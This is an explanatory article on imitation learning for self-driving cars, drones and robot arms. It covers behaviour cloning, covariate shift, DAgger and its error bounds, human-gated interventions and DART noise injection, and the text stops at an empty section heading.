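# Human-in-the-loop and interactive imitation learning for driving and robot policies

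## Learning to drive or handle objects from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a car or robot learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. The expert is usually a person at a steering wheel or guiding a robot arm by remote control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project of the late 1980s, among the earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network had one hidden layer of five units and converted 30-by-32-pixel camera images into steering commands.

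In basic imitation learning, engineers record demonstrations, train a network on them and release the result. In the interactive form, a partly trained network acts in the world while a human watches and corrects its mistakes as they occur. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) surveys this form for robot hands. Because the interactive form lets a network control a car or robot before its training is finished, anyone choosing between the two has to weigh safety after training against danger during it.

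### Behaviour cloning

Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a function, here a neural network, that takes in what the car or robot senses and outputs its next action. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions with adjustable parameters θ. The survey strictly defines a demonstration as one recorded state together with the action the expert took in it, though most people also use the word for a whole recorded run. A rollout is one run of the policy itself, in the world or in a simulator.

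Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a table of questions and answers. For each recorded state sᵢ the network proposes an action, and training compares the proposal with the expert's action aᵢ. With N recorded pairs and the commonest measure of error, the quantity to make small (the loss) is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

where π(sᵢ; θ) is the network's proposal. A well-known road car from the chip company NVIDIA worked almost exactly this way. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, had collected about 72 hours of human driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and trained a network to minimise the squared difference between its steering command and the human's. They expressed steering as one divided by the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road.

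Some newer systems penalise the absolute error instead of the square, and others raise the probability that the network assigns to the expert's action. Squared error favours the average of the demonstrated actions, so if half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the lowest error is to drive into it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance on which a cloned policy that could represent several alternative actions succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 6.7% for squared-error regression. Averaging is separate from the problem that matters most here, which is that all these losses are summed only over states the expert visited.

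In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their outcomes, and shifts towards actions that earn more. Because it doesn't have to copy its teachers, it can outperform them or learn without them. But it learns by trial and error, which Welte and Rayyes describe as potentially hazardous and costly on real hardware.

### Four seconds of lane keeping

In an example with invented numbers, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) down a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. The car is 1.8 metres wide, so its centre can stray 85 centimetres from the middle of the lane before a wheel reaches the line. The network steering it learned by copying a human driver who rarely strayed more than 30 centimetres. The sequence follows the account of a learned steering controller in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle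 Lateral Control* (2026).

In the first second, the network steers slightly to the right, enough to follow a bend with a radius of 2.3 kilometres. An error of this size on the recordings would add almost nothing to the loss. At the end of that second, the car is 9 centimetres off centre and pointing half a degree to the right.

After one second, the camera view has shifted slightly. The recordings contain only a few similar views, and the network stops turning right but fails to turn back. The car keeps its half-degree angle and ends up 26 centimetres from the middle.

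The car is now at the edge of what the human demonstrated. In the third second, the network's output is a guess based on demonstrated views that do not quite match the current one, and the car turns another degree the wrong way and is now 61 centimetres off course.

In the fourth second, the lane line appears in a part of the image where it never appeared in the training pictures. The error stays large, the angle grows by another degree, and a wheel crosses the line within the first half-second. By the end of the fourth second, the middle of the car is 1.3 metres from where it should be.

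This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions lead it into is called covariate shift. Osa and colleagues borrow the term from general machine learning, where it covers any case in which the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. In driving, the network's steering affects which images it sees next, whereas a network that sorts photographs has no such influence. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that an expert who always drives near the centre of the road never demonstrates how to come back from the side. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that without examples of recovery "the car will slowly drift off the road", so they added artificially shifted views to the human data. Similarly, a robot arm's slightly misaligned grasp can tilt a cup into a position that does not appear in the recordings. *ELLIPSE*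 (2026), on planning a mobile robot's path, lists collision and rollover among the consequences of covariate shift.

So a small error on recordings is weak evidence of good driving. Closed-loop evaluation, in which the policy's actions change what it sees next, is more informative. But small errors don't always lead to the collapse that the example suggests. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of driving. The policy made 20 decisions a second, and its steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Kieto's own runs, it then drove for hours without a collision, on routes inside and outside the training set.

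That result is limited evidence against the idea that cloned policies must drift. The car was alone on the road. It received points along the lane centre, computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, which no real camera supplies. The recordings also began from randomised poses up to 25 centimetres and three degrees off, so they included a little recovery. Kieto classes the result as an observation and gives no measured failure rate. The author recalls that an earlier version, cloned from about seven minutes of manual driving, hit something in roughly one rollout in ten.

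### What cloned policies look like now

Two kinds of system dominate current work. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor data, into a planned path and speed. Older designs chained separate modules for detecting lanes, predicting traffic and planning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes language as input. In the design described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a visual encoder converts camera images into a form that a language model can process. The language model combines them with the robot's joint readings and a written instruction, such as "Pick up the red block and place it in the bowl", and a decoder turns the result into motor commands. The pretrained parts provide broad knowledge of objects and words, but VLAs learn how to move mostly through behaviour cloning, which is the training method for most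 of them according to the same survey.

Datasets have grown far beyond NVIDIA's 72 hours, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) advertises more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot trajectories in its title. That much data presumably covers many of the missing situations, but researchers still report drift. *Failing Forward* (2026) notes that VLAs trained mainly on successful runs often cannot recover from an unexpected or mistaken state. *InfraVLA* (2026), on a mobile robot that also uses cameras mounted in its surroundings, adds recovery data for this reason and concentrates it on situations that were new to the pretrained model. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists action chunking as a partial remedy. The policy commits to a short sequence of actions at once, so it has fewer chances to go wrong.

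In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving model, on a closed-loop simulator benchmark. Collisions accounted for about 80% of the routes it failed. The car also came within two seconds of hitting something far more often when SimLingo was driving than in the expert data it had learned from. The researchers think this is likely because small errors compound until the car is in situations the data hardly cover.

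*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) tests that reading more directly. It describes cloning human driving logs as the dominant way to train end-to-end driving models. The researchers trained one network design in a fast simulator by different methods, adapted each version to real camera images in the same way, and scored the results in a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes. The cloned version scored 18.6. A version that learned from a teacher program's answers in situations reached through its own driving scored 30.1, and 33.2 when copies of it also drove the other cars. Since the network and the adaptation stayed the same, the gap most likely comes from the training situations. In one example, the researchers started the car near the edge of the road. The cloned policy steered too little and ran off, while the teacher-trained policy slowed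 and returned to the lane.

With a stronger planner, cloned from human trajectories, the gap shrank to 35.7 against 38.5, and the cloned policy did better on the hardest scenes. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to its fast driving, which let it outrun the aggressive cars around it. Its collisions happened at 5.27 metres per second on average, against 1.95 for the other policy.

### Ways for a human to enter training

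If the training data lack the situations that the learner's own actions create, someone has to let the learner act and then supply what the expert would have done in those situations. This person is the supervisor, who can contribute in different ways.

The supervisor can label the learner's driving afterwards. A computer records what the learner sees as it drives, and a person later goes through the recording and writes down the right action for each moment. DAgger, the 2011 algorithm behind much of this field, trains the learner on such labels. Because the supervisor isn't controlling the car while the learner drives, this method is safe in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

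Alternatively, a supervisor can watch the learner act, take control when something seems to be going wrong, and hand control back once the danger has passed. The period of human control is called an intervention, and the method is called human-gated because the human decides when control switches. The recordings then show both the problem and the recovery. *InfraVLA* uses a version of this scheme in which the supervisor drives the robot back to the demonstrated path, and adds only that return segment to the training set.

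Continuous supervision is tiring. In robot-gated schemes, the supervisor can do something else until the learner, or a monitor attached to it, signals for help. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme that signals when the situation looks novel or success looks improbable. This approach depends on the machine detecting when it can't handle a situation.

A supervisor can teach without demonstrating. People can label a rollout a success or a failure, or pick the better of two rollouts, and a second network can learn from those judgements to produce the reward for reinforcement learning. This suits tasks that are easier to judge than to perform. Lastly, a supervisor can veto an action, blocking it without offering a replacement. A timely veto prevents an accident but teaches the learner little, because it rules out one action without showing a better one.

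Many experiments replace the human with a program. Zhong and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues both use software experts that can access the simulator's hidden information, such as the exact positions of other cars. These experiments give good evidence on whether corrections help a policy, but they don't test whether a person could provide those corrections without too much time or effort.

### Safety during training, safety afterwards, and the supervisor's time

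Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation", and count human effort separately. Safety during learning and safety during operation are worth separating because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Training-time safety is how many collisions, lane departures and other failures happen while the policy is learning. Deployment safety is how often the finished policy fails when it acts without correction. Supervision load is the human attention a method needs, for watching as well as correcting.

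Published figures often fail to separate these. Bojarski and colleagues rated their car by "autonomy". In simulation, they counted an intervention each time the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, which the car in the example above would have done after about 3.6 seconds. Autonomy was the share of driving time left after subtracting six seconds per intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. On the road, they measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, and got about 98% on a typical drive in New Jersey. If each takeover there also lasted six seconds, that is one every five minutes. This figure is only an indirect measure of deployment safety, since a driver who takes over in time also prevents us from seeing what the car would have done next. It is a badly misleading measure of supervision load, because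 someone who must be ready to take over at any moment has to watch the road for the whole drive.

No method is safer during training than behaviour cloning, because the policy never acts until training is over and so can't cause failures. The humans who record the demonstrations run only the ordinary risks of driving. Every interactive method gives up this advantage because it needs to see the learner's mistakes. In a simulator those mistakes use computing time, but on a road they can endanger people, so some researchers restrict what the learner may try. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* lets a network steer for data collection only after a mathematical check that the controlled car will settle back towards its path. Cloning's advantage ends with training, since a cloned policy that has never made its mistakes under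 supervision makes them for the first time in testing or in use.

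## DAgger: an expert labels the situations the learner gets into

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets a partly trained policy act and asks the expert what it should have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the method, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2011. It works in rounds:

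1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. A mixture of expert and learner performs the task. At each decision the machine follows the expert with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every situation the run visited with the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
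5. They lower β and return to step 2. After the last round they keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The policy that acts in round i is πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, where π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ is the current learner.

The label is always the expert's action, even when the machine followed the learner. Suppose the learner has let the car drift 60 centimetres to the right of the lane centre and now steers further right. The car goes right, but the label for that moment is to steer left.

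In the first round β is 1, so the expert is in full control and the data are ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can shrink by a constant factor each round (e.g. 1, 0.5, 0.25) or drop immediately to zero. Ross and colleagues found that the immediate drop often works best. Keeping the expert partly in control is useful early on, because a barely trained policy gets into situations that a better one will never reach, and labels for those situations are mostly wasted.

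### Two video games and a forest

The researchers tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. The learner was a linear controller, which set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain cloning, extra laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from all its rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

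In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The score was the distance Mario covered on a stage about 4,250 units long. The cloned policy often left him stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get free. DAgger averaged 2,980 when β dropped straight to zero and 3,030 when it halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the score was slightly lower with β at zero because Mario stood in one place in early rounds and filled the data with near-copies of one scene. When β halved each round, an occasional action from the planner got him moving again.

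The DAgger paper also tests handwriting recognition, where the guess at one letter helps predict the next. Training with the correct previous letters as input gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small, probably because the learner's mistakes affect only a small part of what it sees next.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) tested DAgger on a real 420-gram quadcopter with one forward-facing camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while a linear controller chose how fast to move left or right. Indoors, among plastic trees in 11 layouts, the controllers from the first two rounds of training still hit trees or needed the pilot's help, but the third avoided every obstacle on its own. The team then flew the drone outdoors on a light tether, with three rounds of training in each place.

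| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Flying used for training | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Drone's average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Human pilot | over 220 m without hitting a tree | about 80 m per failure |

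The forest drone had a better camera, which probably helped it fly as far despite there being more trees. In the park, 29.3% of failures came from the camera's narrow view. The drone would turn away from one tree, see another, and swerve back into the first, which was no longer in view. More labels wouldn't have fixed this, because the tree wasn't in the image when the drone made the mistake.

These flights show that DAgger can run on real hardware, but they are weaker evidence that it beats cloning. Each round added data as well as new kinds of situation, and the outdoor results compare the rounds with one another, not with a controller cloned from the same amount of piloted flying. In the forest, the second controller did slightly worse than the first. Later drone papers describe further limits. *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014) credits purely reactive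 controllers with good obstacle avoidance, but adds planning because they are short-sighted and struggle to reach a chosen destination. *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016) reports that such controllers don't carry over smoothly to new environments.

### How errors add up over a task

The theoretical case for DAgger compares how fast the total penalty for mistakes can grow with task length under behavioral cloning and under DAgger. In a task of T decisions, each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is outside the lane. The symbol ε is the average chance per decision that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in situations the expert visits.

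As long as the policy agrees with the expert, the two follow the same path. The first disagreement takes the policy somewhere new, and in the worst case every decision from then on costs 1. A disagreement at the first decision can therefore cost T, one at the second T − 1, and so on. If disagreements are equally likely throughout, the expected damage is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is about half of T²ε. If they all fall at the start, it can reach T²ε, so the general limit is

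J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, but leaving it can cost 100, so the expected extra cost can be as high as 10. Researchers have constructed tasks on which cloning really does this badly.

For DAgger, ε is the rate of disagreement in the situations the learner reaches by itself. Imagine a series of runs. In the first, the expert makes all 100 decisions. In the next, the learner makes the first decision and the expert the other 99. Each further run gives the learner one more decision, until it makes all of them. If the learner and the expert agree on the added decision, the expected cost stays the same. If they disagree, it rises by at most u, which is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each added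 decision therefore raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance of a disagreement there, and all T of them together raise it by at most uTε:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With the same numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.1u. (The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.) If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is 100 and the limit is 10, the same as for cloning. Later papers call u the recoverability parameter and write it as μ. Because u is the worst case over every situation the learner can reach, one cliff edge beside the road makes it large.

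Comparing 10 with 0.1u also assumes that ε is the same in both cases, but it may be larger for DAgger. The cloned policy only has to match the expert on the expert's own runs, whereas DAgger's policy has to match the expert in a messier set of situations. With u = 3, DAgger keeps its advantage until its error rate is about 33 times the cloned policy's.

### What the no-regret assumption demands

DAgger also needs some reason to expect that its ε will become small, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell took one from the theory of online learning. There, a learner commits to a policy in each round and only then finds out how much error that policy makes. Its regret is the gap between its average error and that of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight for all the rounds together. A no-regret method makes this gap shrink to zero as the number of rounds N grows:

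(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) → 0

In DAgger, ℓᵢ measures error on the situations from round i. Once β is nearly zero, policy πᵢ produces those situations, so the first term is the policies' average error on their own driving. If the gap vanishes, at least one policy in the series does almost as well on its own driving as the best fixed policy does on all the collected data.

DAgger's guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. One policy must be able to fit all the labels, including those from when the learner performed worst. The training method must also have the no-regret property, and the proof for DAgger's retraining on all past data requires a strongly convex loss, meaning that the error is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The linear controllers for the kart and the drone satisfy this, but the deep neural networks in modern cars and robots don't, so for them the guarantee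 is at best a guide. The number of rounds in the theorem also grows with uT, which would mean hundreds of rounds for T = 100 and u = 3, while the games used 20 and the drone three. The theorem guarantees only that some policy in the series is good, so someone has to find out which one, normally by running the candidates.

### Whether cloning needs so much more data

The contrast between T² and T was long the standard argument for interaction. Older analyses implied that doubling the length of a task could require four times as many demonstrations to keep the total penalty for mistakes the same. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that twice as many are enough if cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network for giving low probability to the expert's action. This matches the best general guarantee for DAgger when u is around 1 and improves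 on it when u is larger.

The proof bounds the chance that a run contains any disagreement between the expert and the learner, rather than adding up disagreements over individual decisions. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and a low value on the demonstrations carries over to the learner's own runs. The expected damage is then at most that chance multiplied by the damage from one spoiled run.

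They also constructed a task with two situations and two actions where every mistake is easy to fix, and showed that no method can beat this rate on it, even if the expert answers questions throughout training. Interaction therefore doesn't always help, though it may still help in many cases.

The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert exactly (realizability), and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do. With a separate policy for each step, cloning again scales with T² and DAgger regains its advantage. If the expert's actions vary in the same situation, even interactive methods may need a number of demonstrations that grows with T², unless a single deviation can change the outcome only a little.

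Foster and colleagues tested cloned policies on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the gap between the policies and their experts did not grow with the length of the task. Each expert was a neural network with the same architecture as its learner, so the realizability condition held by design. The gap did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets correctly, and the researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complicated expert.

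Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task where DAgger has a very large advantage over cloning. The expert's first action follows a pattern that is very hard to learn, but a simple second action repairs any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the hard pattern because the demonstrations never show the repair. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair from a few labels. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it is similar to a robot arm reaching for a cup from an odd angle and then straightening its wrist.

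*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) revisits the comparison between DAgger and cloning by counting labels instead of whole runs. Its version of DAgger, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one moment at random from the run, asks the expert to label only that moment, and updates the policy immediately. The paper lets an interactive label cost C times as much as one recorded moment of demonstration. STAGGER then has a better guarantee than cloning when C is well below R/u, where R is the largest total a run can gain or lose. For example, if R is 100 and u is 5, STAGGER has the better guarantee when an interactive label costs well under 20 times as much as a demonstrated one.

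On four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, STAGGER often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the two easier tasks. Li and Zhang also tested a hybrid that starts from ordinary demonstrations, and in some settings it outperformed either source alone at the same total cost. Neural networks provided the labels in these experiments. A person may find it hard to judge one isolated moment of someone else's driving, which would raise C. The method also reduces labelling by using more runs. Each label comes from a fresh run of an unfinished policy, so collecting a thousand labels would mean putting such a policy in control a thousand times.

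### Steering angles never match exactly

All the limits on cloning above depend on how often the learner picks the same action as the expert. That makes sense for buttons in a game, but if the expert steers 2.30 degrees and the learner 2.31, they count as disagreeing, and this will happen almost every time over a whole drive. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple curve-fitting problem where the average error shrinks steadily with more data but the rate of disagreement stays at 100%. The T²ε limit is then useless, because with ε = 1 and T = 100 it equals 10,000, far above the worst possible cost of 100.

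DAgger's uTε bound has the same weakness. It is useful only when the cost measures how far the learner's commands are from the expert's.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, with continuous actions, cloning error can grow much faster than T². This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. In some of these systems, any smooth and simple policy learned from demonstrations alone can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor growing like 1.05 to the power T. That factor is about 130 over 100 decisions, although it stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend.

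Their proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations and differ only in how they respond to deviations in a direction the demonstrations never reveal. If the learner answers such a deviation x with a correction of a times x, then with one choice of constants, the first machine multiplies the deviation at each step by 1.5 + a, and the second by a − 0.875. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, and no value of a achieves this for both machines. The best compromise gives each a multiplier of about 1.19 in size, so a one-millimetre error grows to about three centimetres in 20 steps. The first machine would settle if left alone, because movement in one direction feeds back into the other, but copying the expert in the demonstrated direction cancels that feedback.

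The researchers simulated a system of this kind. Sending it random commands worked better than any of the learned policies, and plain cloning got worse in use even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. They found several ways out:

- Action chunking avoided the exponential growth because the system settled by itself during each chunk of actions.
- Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary regression.
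- Plain cloning is enough in theory if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

If the system is unstable on its own, though, errors can provably double at every step for any method that learns only from demonstrations, however elaborate its policy. Interaction could still help, but this result doesn't prove that DAgger would succeed on the same systems.

### Which assumptions fit cars and robot arms

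These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. The T² limit assumes a given rate of disagreement between the learner and the expert, while Foster and colleagues assume a given number of demonstrations and a learner that can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues study settings where an exact match is impossible. Li and Zhang allow an exact match but let the learner request labels one at a time. All of these results are worst cases or guarantees, so a cloned policy that drives well does not contradict them.

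Steering angles and joint movements are continuous, so the warning about small errors is more relevant to cars and robot arms than a theory of exact agreement. Some models convert actions into discrete tokens and can train with the logarithmic loss, but rounding leaves an error that can compound in the same way. A car doesn't meet the stability condition. If the driver holds the wheel straight, a half-degree error in heading persists and carries the car steadily towards the edge of the lane. An arm whose motors hold a commanded position comes closer to meeting it, at least until the arm touches something.

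The assumption that the learner can reproduce the expert's behavior also fits these tasks poorly. The forest pilot could remember a tree that had left the picture, but the linear controller saw only the current view. Human drivers use mirrors, sounds and their memory of what other cars just did, and two drivers may handle the same junction differently.

The condition that demonstrations be widely spread is easier to meet. Kieto's randomised starting poses are a simple way to spread them, and noise injection does the same by disturbing the demonstrator's controls to force recoveries. These measures don't require an unfinished policy to control anything, and they may explain why some cloned policies drift far less than the worst case allows.

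How easily a learner can recover from a mistake varies from moment to moment. A car 26 centimetres off centre on an empty road is easy to correct, and so is an arm that has missed a cup by a centimetre. But a car that has pulled out in front of a lorry may be impossible to save, and an arm can't undo dropping a glass. DAgger's theoretical advantage is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct, which is also where it is safest to let the learner make them.

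### Who is driving while the expert labels

DAgger uses the mixing probability β to choose at random whether the expert or the learner is in control, so a high β keeps the expert in charge most of the time but doesn't ensure it when it matters. The expert might be driving on a straight road but not a moment later, when a child steps off the kerb. DAgger's guarantee also requires β to fall almost to zero, because the proof requires the mixture to visit roughly the same situations as the learner would alone. The proof's bound on the difference is uninformative until β is below 1/T. For T = 100, β must be under 1%, which a schedule that halves β each round reaches in the eighth round. From then on, the learner drives almost entirely by itself, even if it still drives badly.

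Ross and colleagues had their drone pilot move a joystick while the learner flew, and the computer recorded the pilot's commands without carrying them out. The pilot could easily choose left or right, but had difficulty judging how hard to turn without seeing the drone respond, and tended to turn too far. The learner could then copy the exaggerated turns and fly worse. Partly for this reason, HG-DAgger, a later method tested on a car, gives the human real control.

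The pilot also had to react to a drone that might suddenly turn towards a tree, so the correct command came late, and this problem got worse at higher speeds. The team added a line on the pilot's screen showing roughly where each command would have sent the drone. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. Slow replay improves the labels but can't prevent a crash, because the flight is already over.

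The pilot could take over or force an emergency landing to reduce the danger. These interventions ended recordings just before the worst moments, so the learner received fewer labels from the situations where it most needed them. The researchers argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay within the safe region. That may be reasonable for a small drone on a tether, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second goes another ten metres under the learner's control if the supervisor takes half a second to notice a bad turn and respond.

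## Teaching recovery without letting the learner take control

Training data can include recoveries even if the learner never takes control. A competent human can demonstrate them when random noise pushes the car or robot off course, and software can add them to the recordings afterwards.

### Random errors in the demonstrator's commands

DART, short for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, adds small random errors to the human's commands during a demonstration. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, model the command that reaches the motors as

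u = π*(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, Σ)

Here π*(x) is the human's command in situation x, and ε is Gaussian noise. The covariance matrix Σ sets the size of the noise in each control and how the noise is correlated across controls. The machine executes the noisy command u, but the recorded label is π*(x). If the noise pushes a gripper to the left and the human steers it back, the recording contains a recovery with the correct label.

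The noise should resemble the errors that the learner will make, so DART fits it in rounds:

1. The human gives some demonstrations, and engineers train a provisional policy on them.
2. At each recorded moment, a computer calculates the difference d between the policy's proposed command and the human's, without carrying out the proposal. The average of d dᵀ over all these moments gives a first estimate, Σ̂. If the policy often misjudges how far to reach but seldom how far to turn, most of the noise goes into the reach.
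3. The engineers rescale the estimate to Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr Σ̂). T is the number of decisions in a run, tr Σ̂ adds up the variances of all the controls, and α is a guess at the total squared error that the finished policy will make over a run.
4. The human demonstrates again with the new noise, and the engineers retrain on everything.

Suppose a provisional policy's steering typically differs from the human's by 0.2 degrees, a variance of 0.04. The finished policy will probably make larger errors on its own runs, where situations are less familiar. If the engineers guess that the squared error will be three times as large, the variance becomes 0.12 and the typical noise is about 0.35 degrees.

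The theory behind DART limits how much worse the policy can do on its own runs than on the noisy demonstrations. If each of the T decisions in a run has an error between 0 and 1, the total errors differ by at most T√(D/2), where D measures how poorly the demonstrations cover the paths the policy takes. For plain cloning, D is infinite as soon as the policy does something the human never would. Gaussian noise makes D finite by giving every path some probability. The guarantee is still weak, because D adds up over all the decisions in a run and the limit is informative only when D is below 2. Above that, the limit is larger than T, and the totals can't differ by more than T anyway.

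The experiments are more persuasive. In simulations of four walking and running bodies, with a trained neural network as the demonstrator, DART matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on two. On the hardest body, a humanoid with 17 controls, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by 5% during data collection. The partly trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. Reward for walking forward is only an indirect measure of falls, but the gap suggests DART was much safer during training.

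The size of the noise seems to matter more than its shape. When Laskey and colleagues replaced the fitted noise with noise from random covariance matrices, the method worked about as well if the overall size was right, and far worse if the noise was too strong or too weak. The method therefore depends a good deal on the guess α, which sets that size.

They also asked four people with robotics experience to teach a Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. Cloned policies cleared the path in 49% of tests. DART policies cleared it in 79% when α was three times the provisional policy's squared error, and in 72% when it was six times. The 62% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 49% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise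 may have been too much for the demonstrators. Their theory assumes that noise doesn't change the human's behaviour, which they acknowledge may not be true. They did not run DAgger on the Toyota robot, so the claim that DART matches DAgger depends on the simulations.

### Human-centred and robot-centred data

An earlier experiment had raised doubts about whether people can do the labelling that DAgger requires. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared two ways to collect data. In human-centred collection, a person operates the robot. In robot-centred collection, the robot acts and the person labels its run afterwards, as in DAgger.

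Ten students taught a simple arm, which could only rotate and extend, to push one block at least 10 centimetres from its neighbours. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more human-centred demonstrations and 40 robot-centred ones. For the robot-centred ones, they watched video of the arm at half speed and used a mouse to indicate what it should have done. The researchers tested each resulting neural network from 30 starting positions. The human-centred policies succeeded about 60% of the time and the robot-centred ones about 40%.

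The labels were part of the problem. Five of the students later operated the arm and then labelled their own recordings with the mouse. The correlation between their actions and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. The robot-centred runs also left the arm in odd positions, from which it had to back up or change direction sharply, and these movements were harder for the networks to learn. The study doesn't establish how much each problem contributed.

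To remove human error, the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 random 15-by-15 grids, using a teacher program that always gave the best move. When the learner was a simple linear classifier, robot-centred collection performed better, though neither method matched the teacher. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the teacher's level at the same rate. Making 30% of the labels random slowed both about equally.

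A simple learner can't copy the teacher everywhere, so it makes many mistakes and must learn which ones matter on the paths it takes. An expressive learner with enough data makes few mistakes on the teacher's path, so it rarely leaves that path. This resembles the realizability condition in Foster and colleagues' later proof. The grids probably also helped the human-centred approach, because moves went in the wrong direction 16% of the time and the teacher's own runs therefore included detours and recoveries, much as they would under DART.

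Robot-centred data can also hurt a simple learner. In another simulation, a point robot had to reach a target in a world where one region made it four times heavier. The teacher never entered that region, and a linear policy cloned from its runs learned the task. DAgger's early policies took the robot into the heavy region, and fitting a single linear policy to labels from both inside and outside it produced a compromise that worked badly.

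### Off-course driving data without swerving

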